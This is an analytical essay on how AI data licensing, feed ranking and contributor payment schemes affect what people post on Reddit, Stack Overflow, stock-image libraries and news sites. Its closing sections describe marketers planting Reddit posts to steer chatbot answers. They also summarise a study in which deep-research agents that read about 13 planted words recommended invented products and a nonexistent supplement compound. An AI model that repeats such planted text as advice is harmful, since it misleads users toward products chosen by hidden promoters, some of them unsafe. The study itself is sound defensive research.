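Retrieval probably has the opposite effect. A chatbot that quotes an insult or a false accusation from Reddit embarrasses its developer, which might then make the chatbot cite Reddit less often. Reddit would lose money if its payments depended on usage. Whether the data is used for training or retrieval, the buyer may face legal claims for copying posts that contain private information or copyrighted material. A cautious buyer might ask the seller to remove such posts or to cover the cost of any claims.

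Advertising probably outweighs all of this at Reddit for now, since it brings in nearly all its revenue. Licensing would be easier to detect as a cause if Reddit began keeping more offensive posts than similar forums that sold advertising but not data.

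## Ranking, page formats and publishers' output

A platform can influence what people write by choosing which posts to show first, even if it removes none. Posts near the top of a feed get more readers, and so more votes and replies. Contributors notice which posts do well and write more posts like them.

Suppose 20% of a forum's posts are product reviews, and the forum changes its feed so that each review gets 1.5 times as many views as any other post. Let s be the reviews' share of all posts and k the boost. If all contributors copied the kinds of post they saw, in proportion to views, the share in the next round would be

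s′ = ks/(ks + 1 − s).

In this hypothetical example, reviews would rise from 20% of posts to 27% after the first round, then to 36%, 46% and 56%. If only one contributor in ten copied what they saw, the first round would raise the share to 20.7%. People outside the platform would not easily notice this slower increase, because no rule would have changed and no posts would have disappeared.

Ranking also affects the vote counts that AI developers buy. If a feed shows one answer to 10,000 people and an equally good one to 1,000, and 2% of readers upvote each, the first gets 200 votes and the second gets 20. A developer could correct for this only if the platform also supplied the number of views.

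### Reddit's feed

Most activity in Reddit's app takes place in the home feed, which mixes posts from many subreddits and helps people discover new ones. Huffman said on a July 2026 earnings call that the feed recommends only posts from the past week, and that the models ranking them take days to update and learn from about 10% of what users do (Reddit, 2026). He wants the feed to include older posts that are still useful, such as parenting advice and book reviews.

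AI developers might benefit from that change, since old posts could collect new comments and corrections. But Huffman's stated reason was to get people to visit more often, which also brings in advertising revenue. When an analyst asked about the feed and data licensing together, Huffman answered the two parts separately and said the licensing strategy had not changed. He did not attribute any ranking change to a licensing contract.

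Reddit has also added video to comments and is working on how to show more video in the home feed. Jen Wong called video a growing format for both users and advertisers. These choices would be odd if Reddit were ranking posts mainly for language model developers. Some developers want video too, but Reddit's main attraction for them is written conversation.

Reddit also machine-translates posts so that new users have something to read in their own language. AI developers have little use for these translations, because their own models can translate the originals. The translations seem to have been more useful for attracting search visitors, at least until recently. EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026) reports that Huffman named lower search rankings for translated pages as one possible reason for Reddit's falling traffic, mainly outside the United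 States.

If Reddit did want to rank posts for retrieval customers, it would have trouble learning what worked, because large swings in its citations would hide the effect of most changes to its feed. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports figures from the tracking company Promptwatch showing that Reddit's average share of citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from 3.83% between 18 July and 7 August 2026 to 0.52% by mid-August. Promptwatch suspected that ChatGPT had changed how it selects sources, but could not rule out a fault in its own data. Reddit's citations in Google's AI Overviews fell by only 11%.

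### The plan to turn Google's visitors into contributors

In September 2025, Reddit proposed a partnership in which Google would encourage its users to contribute actively to Reddit, according to unnamed executives who spoke to Bloomberg. Columbia Journalism Review summarised the aim as getting traffic from Google that "could help generate content for future training". Reddit raised this in the same talks as dynamic pricing.

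The proposal links licensing to the supply of new posts more directly than anything else Reddit has said about its feed or its rules. It was only a plan, though, and Google does not seem to have carried it out by the end of October 2026. Huffman's remarks on four earnings calls suggest that Reddit was still waiting:

- In autumn 2025, about half of Reddit's traffic came from Google, and Huffman said chatbots were "not a traffic driver today", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Reddit*.
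- On the next call, Huffman still wanted Google and OpenAI to send people into subreddit discussions. Reddvisible's *Reddit's AI-Proof Moat*, a marketing newsletter, gives the example of a chatbot telling someone to go and talk to r/audiophile, a subreddit about sound equipment.
- In July 2026, he said Reddit was "still looking for that win-win" with AI Overviews.
- In October, he said that Google's AI Mode "does not drive traffic".

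A confidential agreement might include some version of the plan. But if Google had been sending Reddit many new contributors, Huffman would have had little reason to complain.

Reddit has been trying to recruit contributors without Google's help. It redesigned the forms for writing posts and comments, and it now steers people towards subreddits where their posts are likely to succeed. Many subreddits automatically remove posts from new accounts, a practice that Huffman said had "not aged well". He wants language models to help moderators let in good newcomers while keeping out spammers. These changes affect which posts stay up. AI developers would probably welcome more human writing, but Reddit also needs active users for its advertising business.

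The proposal might not add much to Reddit's output even if Google adopted it. Reddit gained about a billion posts and comments between its first- and second-quarter reports in 2026, or roughly 11 million a day. In mid-2026 it had roughly 77 million logged-out visitors a day. If one in a thousand of them wrote one post or comment a day, Reddit's daily output would rise by 77,000, or about 0.7%. A 10% increase would require about one in seventy to do so. The newcomers could still matter out of proportion to their numbers if they knew about subjects that existing users rarely discuss.

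### What Stack Overflow sells beyond text

Stack Overflow's data includes a detailed record of how people judged and improved its answers. AI developers can use this record to choose better training text and can also use the votes as preference data, but each part of the record has weaknesses.

| Record | What it can tell a developer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Which answers readers liked | Early and prominent answers collect more votes |
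| Accepted answer | Which answer the asker chose | A better answer may arrive later |
| Edit history | How people corrected or clarified a post | Many edits only change the formatting |
| Reputation | How other users received an author's past posts | Popular subjects and long membership earn more points |

Stack Overflow had all of these features long before it began charging AI developers, so they don't meet the timing condition in the test for shaping. The company is selling records it collected to help readers find good answers.

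A newer set of products comes much closer to passing. In November 2025 the company announced tools for Stack Overflow Internal, a private version of the site for businesses' own staff. Chandrasekar said the new direction was inspired by business customers who were already using the company's API for training, according to *Stack Overflow is remaking itself into an AI data provider*. The tools export each question and answer with information about who answered, when, on what subject and whether the content was internally consistent. They combine this information into a reliability score that indicates how far an AI agent should trust the answer.

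The timing and stated motive fit, and the score is mainly for software. However, these customers are paying for tools to manage their own employees' knowledge, which is different from an AI laboratory licensing the public site. The score also helps an agent choose between answers when it fetches them, so it serves retrieval, although customers' interest in training helped inspire the product.

Another planned feature would let an AI agent post a question when it could not find an answer. Employees would then spend some of their time writing the missing answers. This resembles Demand Media's list of titles, except that the business paying for the answer is also harmed if it is wrong. The agent would not post a question when it treated a wrong answer as correct, so those gaps would be missed.

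New features on the public site are harder to interpret. In a 2024 essay, *The changing state of the Internet and related business models*, Stack Overflow complains that AI developers use contributors' work without credit and asks how sites like its own can keep making money. It also says it wants its communities to stay open. A company in that position might introduce a looser question format or an AI assistant to produce more data for sale, or equally because people had stopped asking questions.

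### The fall in new posts

People were posting less on Stack Overflow well before its first licensing contracts. The site received about 110,000 questions and answers a week in 2016 and about 60,000 in 2022. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, the number had fallen to about 40,000.

The best evidence that ChatGPT caused much of this last drop comes from *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024). They compared Stack Overflow with four sites where ChatGPT was less likely to replace human answers. Two were for mathematics, and ChatGPT was then bad at advanced mathematics. The other two were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, and ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China.

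Their main equation was

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × treated + error.

The site effect accounts for some sites being busier than others, and the week effect removes changes that affect every site at once. "Treated" equals 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much further posting fell on Stack Overflow than on the other sites. For example, a drop from 60,000 posts to 40,000 leaves 67%. If the other sites kept 89% of their posts, Stack Overflow's relative decline would be 25%, because 0.67 divided by 0.89 is about 0.75.

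The study found a relative decline of about 25% after six months, and an average of 15% over the whole period. This method works only if the sites would otherwise have followed similar trends, as they had before ChatGPT's release. The estimate is probably too low, since some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too.

Licensing explains very little of this fall. The data end in May 2023, about a month after Stack Overflow announced that it would charge AI developers and about nine months before it launched its paid API. Later declines could have other causes, including contributors' anger at the deals.

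Posting fell among new and expert users alike, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so the lost posts were not just easy questions from beginners. Posting fell most for widely used programming languages, such as Python and JavaScript. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that models have more training data for these languages, which may make ChatGPT a better substitute for asking people. New posts would therefore shift towards less common languages, although Stack Overflow had not decided to favour them. An AI developer buying the live feed might find this shift useful, because it already has plenty of material on the popular languages, but it would get fewer posts overall.

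### Academic publishers

Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, and Wiley, another academic publisher, both earn money from AI developers. If that income rose with the number of articles, it might encourage them to publish weaker research. Informa's upfront $10 million from Microsoft does not depend on the number of articles, although publishing more could help with later payments or another contract.

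Even if licensing fees depended on the number of articles, they might have little effect on journals. Suppose a developer paid $10 million a year for 2 million articles, at a flat rate per article. Each additional article would bring in $5 a year. Many journals also charge authors to make an article free to read, and a $2,000 charge would equal 400 years of those payments. The figures are invented, but they suggest that author charges give publishers a much stronger reason to accept more papers than AI licensing does.

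Books may be different, because an old textbook that no longer sells might be worth scanning if an AI developer would pay for it. Licensing could then add carefully edited material to training data, although some of it would be out of date.

### News publishers

News publishers have changed most clearly in response to retrieval. Some publications have opened Reddit accounts so that chatbots will pick up their material there, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025). This changes where their work appears and perhaps how they summarise it, but it does not show that editors commission different stories. Publishers also don't need a licensing deal for this, because chatbot companies get the posts from Reddit.

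In July 2026, Reuters, Politico, USA Today, The Economist and People Inc. were also weighing how, or whether, to keep working with Google, according to The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content*. Over the year to June, visits from Google fell by 23% at Politico, about 25% at CNN and more than 85% at Business Insider. AI Overviews are probably part of the reason, though Google disputes that they harm the web and says it still sends out billions of clicks a day.

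Losing that many readers could affect a newsroom's output more than a licence does. A publisher with less advertising income may hire fewer reporters or drop subjects that depended on search traffic. A flat fee could help pay reporters without favouring any story, while payment for retrieval would bring in little money for a long investigation that few people ask about.

Page formats are harder to attribute to AI customers. Short summaries and headings phrased as questions make an article easier for a chatbot to quote, but publishers already used them for search engines. Researchers could test this by comparing similar publishers before and after some of them signed usage-based deals. If only the publishers that signed changed their pages, and the changes did not also bring in more readers, licensing would be a likely cause.

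Search ranking can also pressure publishers to let AI developers use their work. The Next Web reports that opting out of Google's AI training can lower a site's position in ordinary search results. A publisher might therefore allow training to keep its readers, even if nobody pays for the content. Britain's competition regulator has ordered Google to let publishers opt out without that penalty, and Google is testing the change there first.

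## Paying contributors when their work becomes training data

Some image libraries share their licensing revenue with the people who made the content, and some firms pay people to make photographs, video or speech for AI training. These payments could affect what people make more directly than platform-level contracts do, because they go to the person who decides what to upload. But contributors may also change their behaviour without being paid, because they find out that an AI system is learning from their work.

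### The Unsplash experiment

The best evidence on how contributors react when their work is used to train AI comes from Unsplash, a site where photographers let other people use their pictures for free. In the summer of 2020, Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 images for training AI, including commercial systems. It did not pay the photographers whose work it included or let them opt out.

*Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared these photographers with others whose work Unsplash had left out of the release. The two groups had behaved similarly beforehand, so a gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the release.

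Photographers whose pictures Unsplash had released in the dataset uploaded around 40% fewer new images than the others, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works. They were also significantly more likely to leave Unsplash. Few photographers would have thought of an AI model as a competitor in 2020, and the fall in uploads became steeper after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available.

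Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors, and so did people with more pictures in the dataset. Contributors whose work Unsplash had released were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that rules out AI training. That suggests they cared about training use in particular, although they may have had other reasons to join a service with paying customers.

Many of the photographers also post on Instagram, where their activity did not change significantly. So they do not seem to have moved their pictures there or simply lost interest in posting photographs online. Still, the researchers did not ask anyone why they had left or slowed down.

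The researchers estimate that over three years the release also reduced the variety of new images on Unsplash by about 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%. These effects are much smaller than the fall in uploads, perhaps because other photographers covered many of the same subjects. The long-term loss of data is harder to estimate. The 2025 version of the paper, retitled *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, extrapolates a 39% loss of new data in its main text but a loss of about half in its introduction.

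Nobody in the dataset was paid, so the study measures how people respond to training use but does not directly measure how they respond to payment. Payment might have kept the photographers who left, or it might have kept only some of them and attracted new people who uploaded whatever earned the most.

Training AI on contributions may not discourage all contributors. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* models people who contribute because they want a shared resource to be good but are tempted to leave the work to others. In the model, once an AI trained on their contributions can produce similar ones, people have more reason to make contributions that take more effort, and overall quality rises. This seems more plausible for someone correcting a reference work than for a photographer who posts pictures to get noticed.

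### Contributor funds and commissioned content

Shutterstock set up its Contributor Fund in 2022, when it began supplying pictures to OpenAI on a larger scale. The company puts part of its revenue from licensing datasets to AI developers into the fund. It divides the money among contributors in proportion to how much of their content it supplied, according to *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026). Contributors can opt out of future datasets. The fund may become more important to them, because Shutterstock (2026) announced a major expansion of its training datasets in March and called data licensing a rapidly growing business.

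Adobe trained its image generator, Firefly, partly on images from its own library, Adobe Stock. In 2023 it paid the library's contributors a bonus based on how many of their approved images it had used for training and how many times customers had licensed those images over the previous year. Counting licences makes the bonus harder to inflate, since an image that nobody licenses adds only to the image count.

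Both schemes mainly pay for pictures that people had already made to sell to ordinary customers. With a commission, the buyer decides what gets made. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that Adobe was offering photographers and artists $120 for a set of more than 100 short video clips to train its video generator. It asked for footage of people walking, showing emotions such as joy and anger, and using objects such as phones, along with simple shots of hands, feet and eyes. The pay averaged about $2.62 per minute of video.

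Other rates from that time were similarly modest. Reuters reported the same month that AI companies were generally willing to pay $1 to $2 for a photograph, $2 to $4 for a short video and $100 to $300 for an hour of longer film. Data firms charged these prices, so the person who made the content might receive much less. One supplier told Reuters it passed on about 20% to 30% of each deal to the owners of the photographs, podcasts and medical data it sourced. The market has grown since, and the rates have probably changed. Data firms now advertise to photographers. Wirestock's *Generative AI Resources*, for example, includes a guide to earning money by contributing to AI training datasets.

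Commissioned clips easily meet all four conditions for shaping. Adobe requested them after it had started building AI products, and it said what they were for. Few people would want to watch a hundred clips of hands and feet, and it is hard to think of another reason to film them. But commissions do not show that a platform is changing what its readers see, because the clips can go straight to the developer.

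The effect of contributor funds is much less clear, because nobody seems to have published a study of whether people changed what they uploaded after Shutterstock or Adobe started paying them for AI training. If a fund pays a few cents a picture, most photographers may ignore it and keep working for ordinary buyers. The people most likely to respond are those who can produce pictures for less than that. Quora may have had a similar experience when it paid users for questions.

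### One contributor with a thousand files

Suppose a library has a $10,000 fund and 100 contributors, each with 100 distinct photographs. If it divides the fund equally among the files, each photograph earns $1 and each contributor gets $100.

One contributor, Ana, then makes nine near-copies of each of her photographs by cropping them slightly or changing the colours. She now has 1,000 of the library's 10,900 files, so she gets about $917 and everyone else gets about $92. The copies give the AI developer almost nothing new, and Ana's extra $817 comes entirely from the other 99 contributors.

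To see how far Ana would go, let F be the fund, N the number of files belonging to everyone else and k the number belonging to Ana. She receives

Fk/(N + k),

and one more file adds roughly

FN/(N + k)².

With F = 10,000, N = 9,900 and k = 100, the first copy is worth 99 cents. The value falls slowly as Ana's share grows, and is still 83 cents when she has 1,000 files. If software can make and upload a copy for one cent, each new copy earns her a profit until she has nearly 90,000 files. At that point she would collect about $9,000, or 90% of the fund, after spending less than $900.

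Other contributors can do the same. If all of them make nine copies of each photograph, the library has 100,000 files worth 10 cents each, and everyone is back to $100 despite the extra work. But anyone who stops copying while the others continue earns only about $10.

The library may have little reason to prevent this. If the developer pays a flat fee, the copies do not change the size of the fund, and honest contributors bear most of the cost. If the developer pays by the file, the library earns more from copies until the developer notices. However, a library can compare files and reject obvious copies, and a developer can remove duplicates before training.

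AI-generated pictures are harder to filter. Ana could generate 900 new images that do not closely match anything in the library, with about as little effort as copying. Chaimanowong warns that payment by volume could encourage people to submit large amounts of AI-generated content unless the platform can detect it. Existing detectors often do badly on output from unfamiliar models and on pictures that have been scaled or rotated. Some AI companies attach watermarks or other labels to what their models produce, but taking a screenshot can remove them.

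A flood of generated images would be worse for the developer than duplicates, because models trained on other models' output instead of human work can get worse, a problem called model collapse. The developer might be paying for human photographs through a fund that rewards people for replacing them with generated ones.

### Paying for measured contribution

A fairer fund would pay people according to how much their work improves the model. The best-known way to measure this is Data Shapley, a method based on cooperative game theory. A contributor's value is how much the model's test score rises when their data is added to the training set, averaged over every possible order of adding the contributors' data.

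This removes Ana's profit as long as nobody else has similar photographs. Suppose one of her pictures is worth $1 to the model and she uploads nine perfect copies of it. Whichever of the ten files comes first in an order gets the whole dollar, and the other nine add nothing. Each file comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each is worth 10 cents and Ana still gets $1.

An exact calculation requires training a separate model for each possible combination of contributors. Ten contributors have 1,024 combinations, and for a hundred the number has 31 digits. Sampling 1,000 random orders of a hundred contributors would give an estimate, but it could still take 100,000 training runs. Even at $1 a run, dividing the $10,000 fund would cost $100,000.

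Chaimanowong therefore considers Data Shapley practical only for dividing revenue among a few major data providers. Researchers have found ways to reduce the computation required, for example by training a second model to predict the values or by calculating them during the main training run. Influence functions, another method, estimate how the trained model would change if one item counted slightly more. They avoid retraining but require difficult calculations on a very large matrix, and researchers disagree about whether the results are reliable for large models.

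Contributors can also game payments based on measured contribution. Suppose that Ana and another photographer, Luis, have nearly identical pictures of the same bridge. Either picture gives the model everything it can learn from the pair, so each is worth 50 cents. If Ana uploads nine copies of hers, there are eleven equivalent files and she owns ten of them. Her payment rises to 91 cents and Luis's falls to 9 cents. She could take payment from a photographer with a unique picture in the same way, by uploading copies of that picture.

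The library could treat everything Ana uploads as a single contribution, which would return her share to half, but she could then spread the copies over ten accounts. The library would still have to recognise copies or check identities, even after paying for an expensive measurement. Copying earns the most for common subjects, where many people's photographs overlap, and hardly anything for pictures that nobody else has.

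The choice of test also affects what contributors are paid, as it would affect Reddit's pay if that depended on test scores. If the developer scores the model on how well it draws hands, photographs of hands will be worth more than equally good photographs of bridges. Paying more for hands is useful only if the model draws them badly.

### A bonus for work that earns money

Chaimanowong proposes a cheaper scheme that needs neither an AI detector nor a measure of each work's effect on a model. The platform pays a fixed bonus for every work whose ordinary revenue is above a threshold. The argument depends on AI models producing some kinds of content too often and others too rarely.

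In the model, each creator chooses between making one work by hand, at a cost, and generating one for free. A handmade work matches the creator's own taste, while a generated one is a random draw from whatever the AI tends to produce. Let p be the share of consumers who want a certain kind of work and q the share of works that are of that kind. The creator then earns an amount proportional to

(p/q)ᵃ,

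where a is between 0 and 1. Works therefore earn more when consumers want them and few people supply them.

For example, pictures of dogs might come in two styles, one common and one scarce. The AI produces the common style two-thirds of the time. There are twice as many common pictures as consumers want and half as many scarce ones. If a is ½, a scarce picture earns twice as much as a common one, such as $8 instead of $4.

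A generated picture earns ⅔ × $4 + ⅓ × $8, or about $5.33 on average. If handmade pictures cost $5 to make, a creator who likes the scarce style would net only $3 by working by hand. Everyone therefore uses AI, and the style remains scarce.

The platform now adds a $4 bonus for every picture that earns at least $7. A handmade picture in the scarce style brings in $7 after costs. A generated picture gets the bonus only a third of the time, so its average rises to about $6.67. Some creators switch to working by hand, although the platform doesn't know which pictures are handmade. As they make more pictures in the scarce style, those pictures earn less, and people stop switching once both methods pay the same. The platform has to choose the threshold carefully, because some combinations of threshold and bonus have no stable outcome.

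Chaimanowong finds that this kind of scheme can raise both the platform's profit and the amount of human work, and that under fairly mild conditions a more complicated scheme would not earn the platform more. However, the model lets each creator post at most one work, while a real contributor could generate a thousand pictures for almost nothing. In the example, the bonus raises the average value of a generated picture from $5.33 to $6.67, so it would also increase the reward for flooding the site. The threshold would deny the bonus to unpopular pictures, but some of the thousand would probably meet it.

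The scheme also favours content that consumers like, which is not always what an AI developer needs. Few people would buy Adobe's clips of feet, for example. A platform could use the bonus to keep human photographers working, but it would have to commission the less popular material separately.

### How large a share persuades people to contribute

Contributors who can opt out of training have to weigh the payment against the audience they might lose to a better AI. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies this choice on a platform that runs its own AI and gives part of the AI's revenue to people who share their work with it.

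Let x be the quality of one creator's work, X the total for all creators, and S the amount the other creators share. The AI turns shared work into quality of its own with efficiency e. The platform pays creators a fraction r of the AI's revenue, in proportion to what each shares. Users divide their attention between the AI and the creators according to quality.

A creator who withholds everything gets this share of the total revenue:

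x/(X + eS)

A creator who shares everything makes the AI better, which adds ex to the denominator, but also receives a payment:

x(1 + re)/(X + eS + ex)

The second amount is larger when

r > x/(X + eS).

A creator should share their work only if the platform pays out a larger share of the AI's revenue than the share of attention the creator would get by withholding the work. For example, someone who would get 10% of all attention by withholding should share only if the platform pays out more than 10% of the revenue. A creator can always do at least as well by sharing everything or nothing as by sharing only part of their work.

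The table gives the payout that three creators would need, with e = 0.5 and everyone's quality held fixed.

| Creator's share of all human work | Payout needed if nobody else shares | Payout needed if everyone else shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.9% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% |

Small creators have less to lose from a stronger AI than large creators do, because most of the attention it takes comes from other people. The stronger reaction among professionals than amateurs on Unsplash is consistent with this. However, Unsplash paid nothing, and contributors could withhold work only if they stopped uploading or left.

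Once some creators share their work, the AI draws attention away from everyone, so the rest have less to lose by sharing too. This lets the platform set off a chain reaction with a small payment. Suppose there are 100 equal creators, e is 0.5 and the platform pays out 5% of the AI's revenue. If nobody shares, each creator gets 1% of total revenue. The first to share gets 1.02%, so sharing is worthwhile. If all of them share, each gets only 0.68%, but anyone who stopped sharing would get 0.67%.

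The creators all agree to share their work, and all lose nearly a third of their income. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. With quality fixed, the creators as a group lose from sharing unless the platform pays out all of the AI's revenue. They would do better if the AI attracted new users to the platform, but the basic model rules this out. Still, the example shows that contributors may accept a licensing scheme they would have voted against.

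A small payout also gives people less reason to do good work. Keinan and Ben-Porat find that when creators have equal costs, a higher payout always increases the total quality of what they produce. In their simulations, a platform with a weak AI did best by paying about the minimum needed to get everyone to share. A platform with a powerful AI did better by paying well above the minimum, because the extra work creators produced was worth more to it.

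They also extend the model to several subjects and find that the same rule applies to each one separately. A photographer who takes 40% of the good owl pictures but 1% of the landscapes might share the landscapes and withhold the owl pictures. If the payout was too low to persuade specialists, the training data would be weakest on the subjects they knew best, and a developer who looked only at the number of files might not notice.

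However, the model assumes that the platform can accurately measure the quality of each person's work and pay accordingly. If the platform pays per file instead, sharing may appeal most to people who, like Ana, have many files and little worth protecting.

### When training payments replace sales

In March 2026 the European Parliament called for creators to be paid when their work is used to train AI, and to be allowed to opt out. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) find in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* that such a rule could raise creators' incomes while taking away their remaining customers.

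In the model, a library sells pictures by two photographers, one better than the other, and pictures made by its own AI. Each customer has a taste somewhere between the two photographers' styles. A photographer's picture is worth less to a customer the further it is from that taste, but an AI trained on both photographers' work can match the taste exactly. The photographers get a share of the revenue from their own sales and incur a cost to stay on the platform. If they leave, the AI can no longer use their work and becomes less attractive to customers.

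The library first sets one price for the photographers' pictures and another for AI pictures. The photographers then decide whether to stay and, if the library pays for training data, whether to contribute. Finally, the customers choose what to buy.

Without training payments, the weaker photographer stays only if sales cover the cost of taking part. The library would like to sell more AI pictures, because it keeps all of that revenue, but it prices human pictures low so that the weaker photographer has enough customers to stay.

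With training payments, the library divides a share of the AI revenue equally among the photographers. That payment alone keeps the weaker photographer on the platform, so the library can raise the price of human pictures and push customers towards the AI without losing the training data.

The table shows one of Luo and colleagues' examples, scaled up to 1,000 customers and converted into dollars. The photographers receive 30% of the revenue from their own pictures, plus 30% of the AI revenue when the library pays for training.

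| | Before AI | AI without training payments | AI with training payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photographer's picture | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | none on sale | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Pictures sold by the better photographer | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Pictures sold by the weaker photographer | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| AI pictures sold | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Better photographer's income | $351 | $367 | $904 |
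| Weaker photographer's income | $103 | $52 | $763 |
| Library's income | $1,059 | $4,289 | $3,889 |

Staying costs the weaker photographer about $52, so without training payments the library leaves just enough sales to cover that. With payments, this photographer sells nothing but earns almost fifteen times as much as without them. The AI is equally good and costs the same in both cases, so the photographer loses sales entirely because human pictures are priced higher.

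The library earns about 9% less when it pays photographers for training, so in this case it would pay only if the law required it. Customers lose as well. Without training payments, the pictures they buy are worth $621 more to them than they pay. With payments, the difference falls to $28. The photographers gain more than the library and its customers lose combined, mostly because AI pictures match people's tastes better.

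If the AI improves further, the better photographer eventually sells nothing either, and both earn only training payments. The result is weaker if customers struggle to get what they want from the AI, and if writing prompts is hard enough, they go back to buying from the weaker photographer.

In this example, dividing the AI revenue according to the quality of each photographer's work would move about $208 from the weaker photographer to the better one without changing what customers buy. But if the weaker photographer's work hardly improved the AI, a quality-based payment might be too small to stop them from leaving. An equal split would keep them, but it would mean paying for data that adds little.

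The photographers in the model have a lot of power because there are only two of them and training the AI requires work from both. In a library with hundreds of thousands of contributors, one person's departure would make almost no difference, so the library would have less reason to protect anyone's sales. It would also have less reason if it kept permanent rights to the pictures it already held. The threat of leaving matters more when many contributors leave together or when the developer needs a steady supply of new work, and the Unsplash results suggest that both can happen.

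Luo and colleagues treat what photographers make as fixed, and they leave open how training payments would affect new work. A photographer who still sells to people learns something from which pictures they buy. One whose only income is training payments has only the payment rule as a guide. Under an equal split, a better picture would earn that photographer almost nothing extra, and under a split by volume it would earn no more than a bad one.

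## Marketers who post in order to influence AI answers

Some marketers plant posts on Reddit so that chatbots will recommend their products. They can profit from this without receiving any of the licensing money. The industry calls the practice answer engine optimisation (AEO) or generative engine optimisation (GEO), though both terms also cover honest work, such as writing clearer product pages. The problem on Reddit is people who promote a brand while posing as ordinary users.

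### Why a heavily cited forum attracts planted posts

Earlier in 2026, Reddit was the most-cited site across ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI products, according to figures from the marketing software company Semrush that Hello Partner reported. People often ask chatbots which product to buy, and Reddit has many opinions about products. Anyone can open an account and comment under a pseudonym, so a brand can add its message to a page that chatbots already use, which is much easier than getting its own page to rank well.

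Brands are also losing visitors from ordinary search. Customers of HubSpot, another marketing software company, had 27% less traffic from unpaid search results in April 2026 than a year earlier, according to PPC Land (2026).

An invented example shows why planting can pay. Suppose 10,000 people read chatbot answers that draw on one thread, and five of them buy a product that the seller planted there. At a profit of $40 per sale, the seller makes $200. At Kelly's illustrative price of $0.002 per call, Reddit would make $20 from the same answers. The seller's costs may be tiny. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) puts the price of enough fake votes to make a planted post prominent at about 40 cents, excluding the account and the writing.

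### r/biohackers

The subreddit r/biohackers covers supplements, experimental drugs and longevity. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that in late May 2026 its moderators stopped allowing new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Members can still discuss both subjects in weekly threads. Peptides include approved drugs such as insulin, but also compounds for muscle growth or anti-ageing that researchers have tested only in animals.

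The moderators blamed a surge of interest in peptides, a flood of AI-written posts, and companies that were "using us for AEO". Some brands simply recommended their products in comments, which one moderator considered normal marketing. The moderators worried more about whole discussions that they believed agencies had planned. These opened with a broad question that everyone had an opinion on, and brand names then appeared among the genuine replies. The accounts had ordinary posting histories, and some belonged to real people whom brands had paid or rewarded, according to TechSpot.

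A moderator described one example to 404 Media for *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app for tracking peptide doses. After several replies, the poster added a link to the app, "since people keep asking". The moderators believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments, and deleted the thread. But a genuine user could also have added the link because people asked for it.

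The moderators relied largely on what one called "pattern recognition", and nobody has independently checked how often they were right. They worried about punishing innocent members, but acted anyway because some of the products could injure people and because teenagers were coming to the subreddit to ask about compounds that might make them taller.

Some companies openly sell Reddit posts as a way to appear in AI answers. RedRover advertises "an army of agents" that publishes blog content and Reddit posts. *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*, a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports that ChatGPT has cited posts from another startup, ReachLLM, within a day. ReachLLM's founder, Shanzila Ahmed, said that Reddit had since removed some of those posts and that the company needed to keep posting to replace what it lost. The reports do not link either company to the posts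 on r/biohackers.

Weekly threads give the moderators fewer places to watch, but they make honest questions harder to find later. The old threads also remain, and a chatbot answering a question about peptides may rely on them more now that fewer new ones are appearing.

AI citations have therefore affected what r/biohackers publishes, but this does not meet the test for shaping, because unpaid volunteers made the change in order to protect readers.

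### How little text was enough

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech measured how vulnerable deep-research agents are to planted text. These agents run many web searches and then write a report with citations. The researchers asked three openly available agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants and antivirus software. Differently worded questions on the same topic often led an agent to the same few pages, many of them Reddit threads.

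The researchers then simulated editing one of these pages to include about 13 words recommending an invented product or business. They altered the search results before the agent received them and posted nothing online.

| Agent | Runs in which the altered page came up | Share of those reports that named the invented product | Share of all reports that named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
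| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The study's headline range of 38–51% covers only the runs in which the altered page came up, so the success rate across all questions was lower, at 22–37%.

Those runs used the short extracts that search engines display. When the agents read full Reddit threads, the planted text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved, but they still named the product in 30–53% of the reports for which an altered page came up. The agents often recommended an invented roadside assistance service but were more cautious about an invented cryptocurrency. In a separate test with 460 questions about supplements and similar compounds, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 46 reports (10%).

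All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by 2026, so a newer one might be harder to fool. The simulation also left out moderators, who might have removed the text before any search engine found it.

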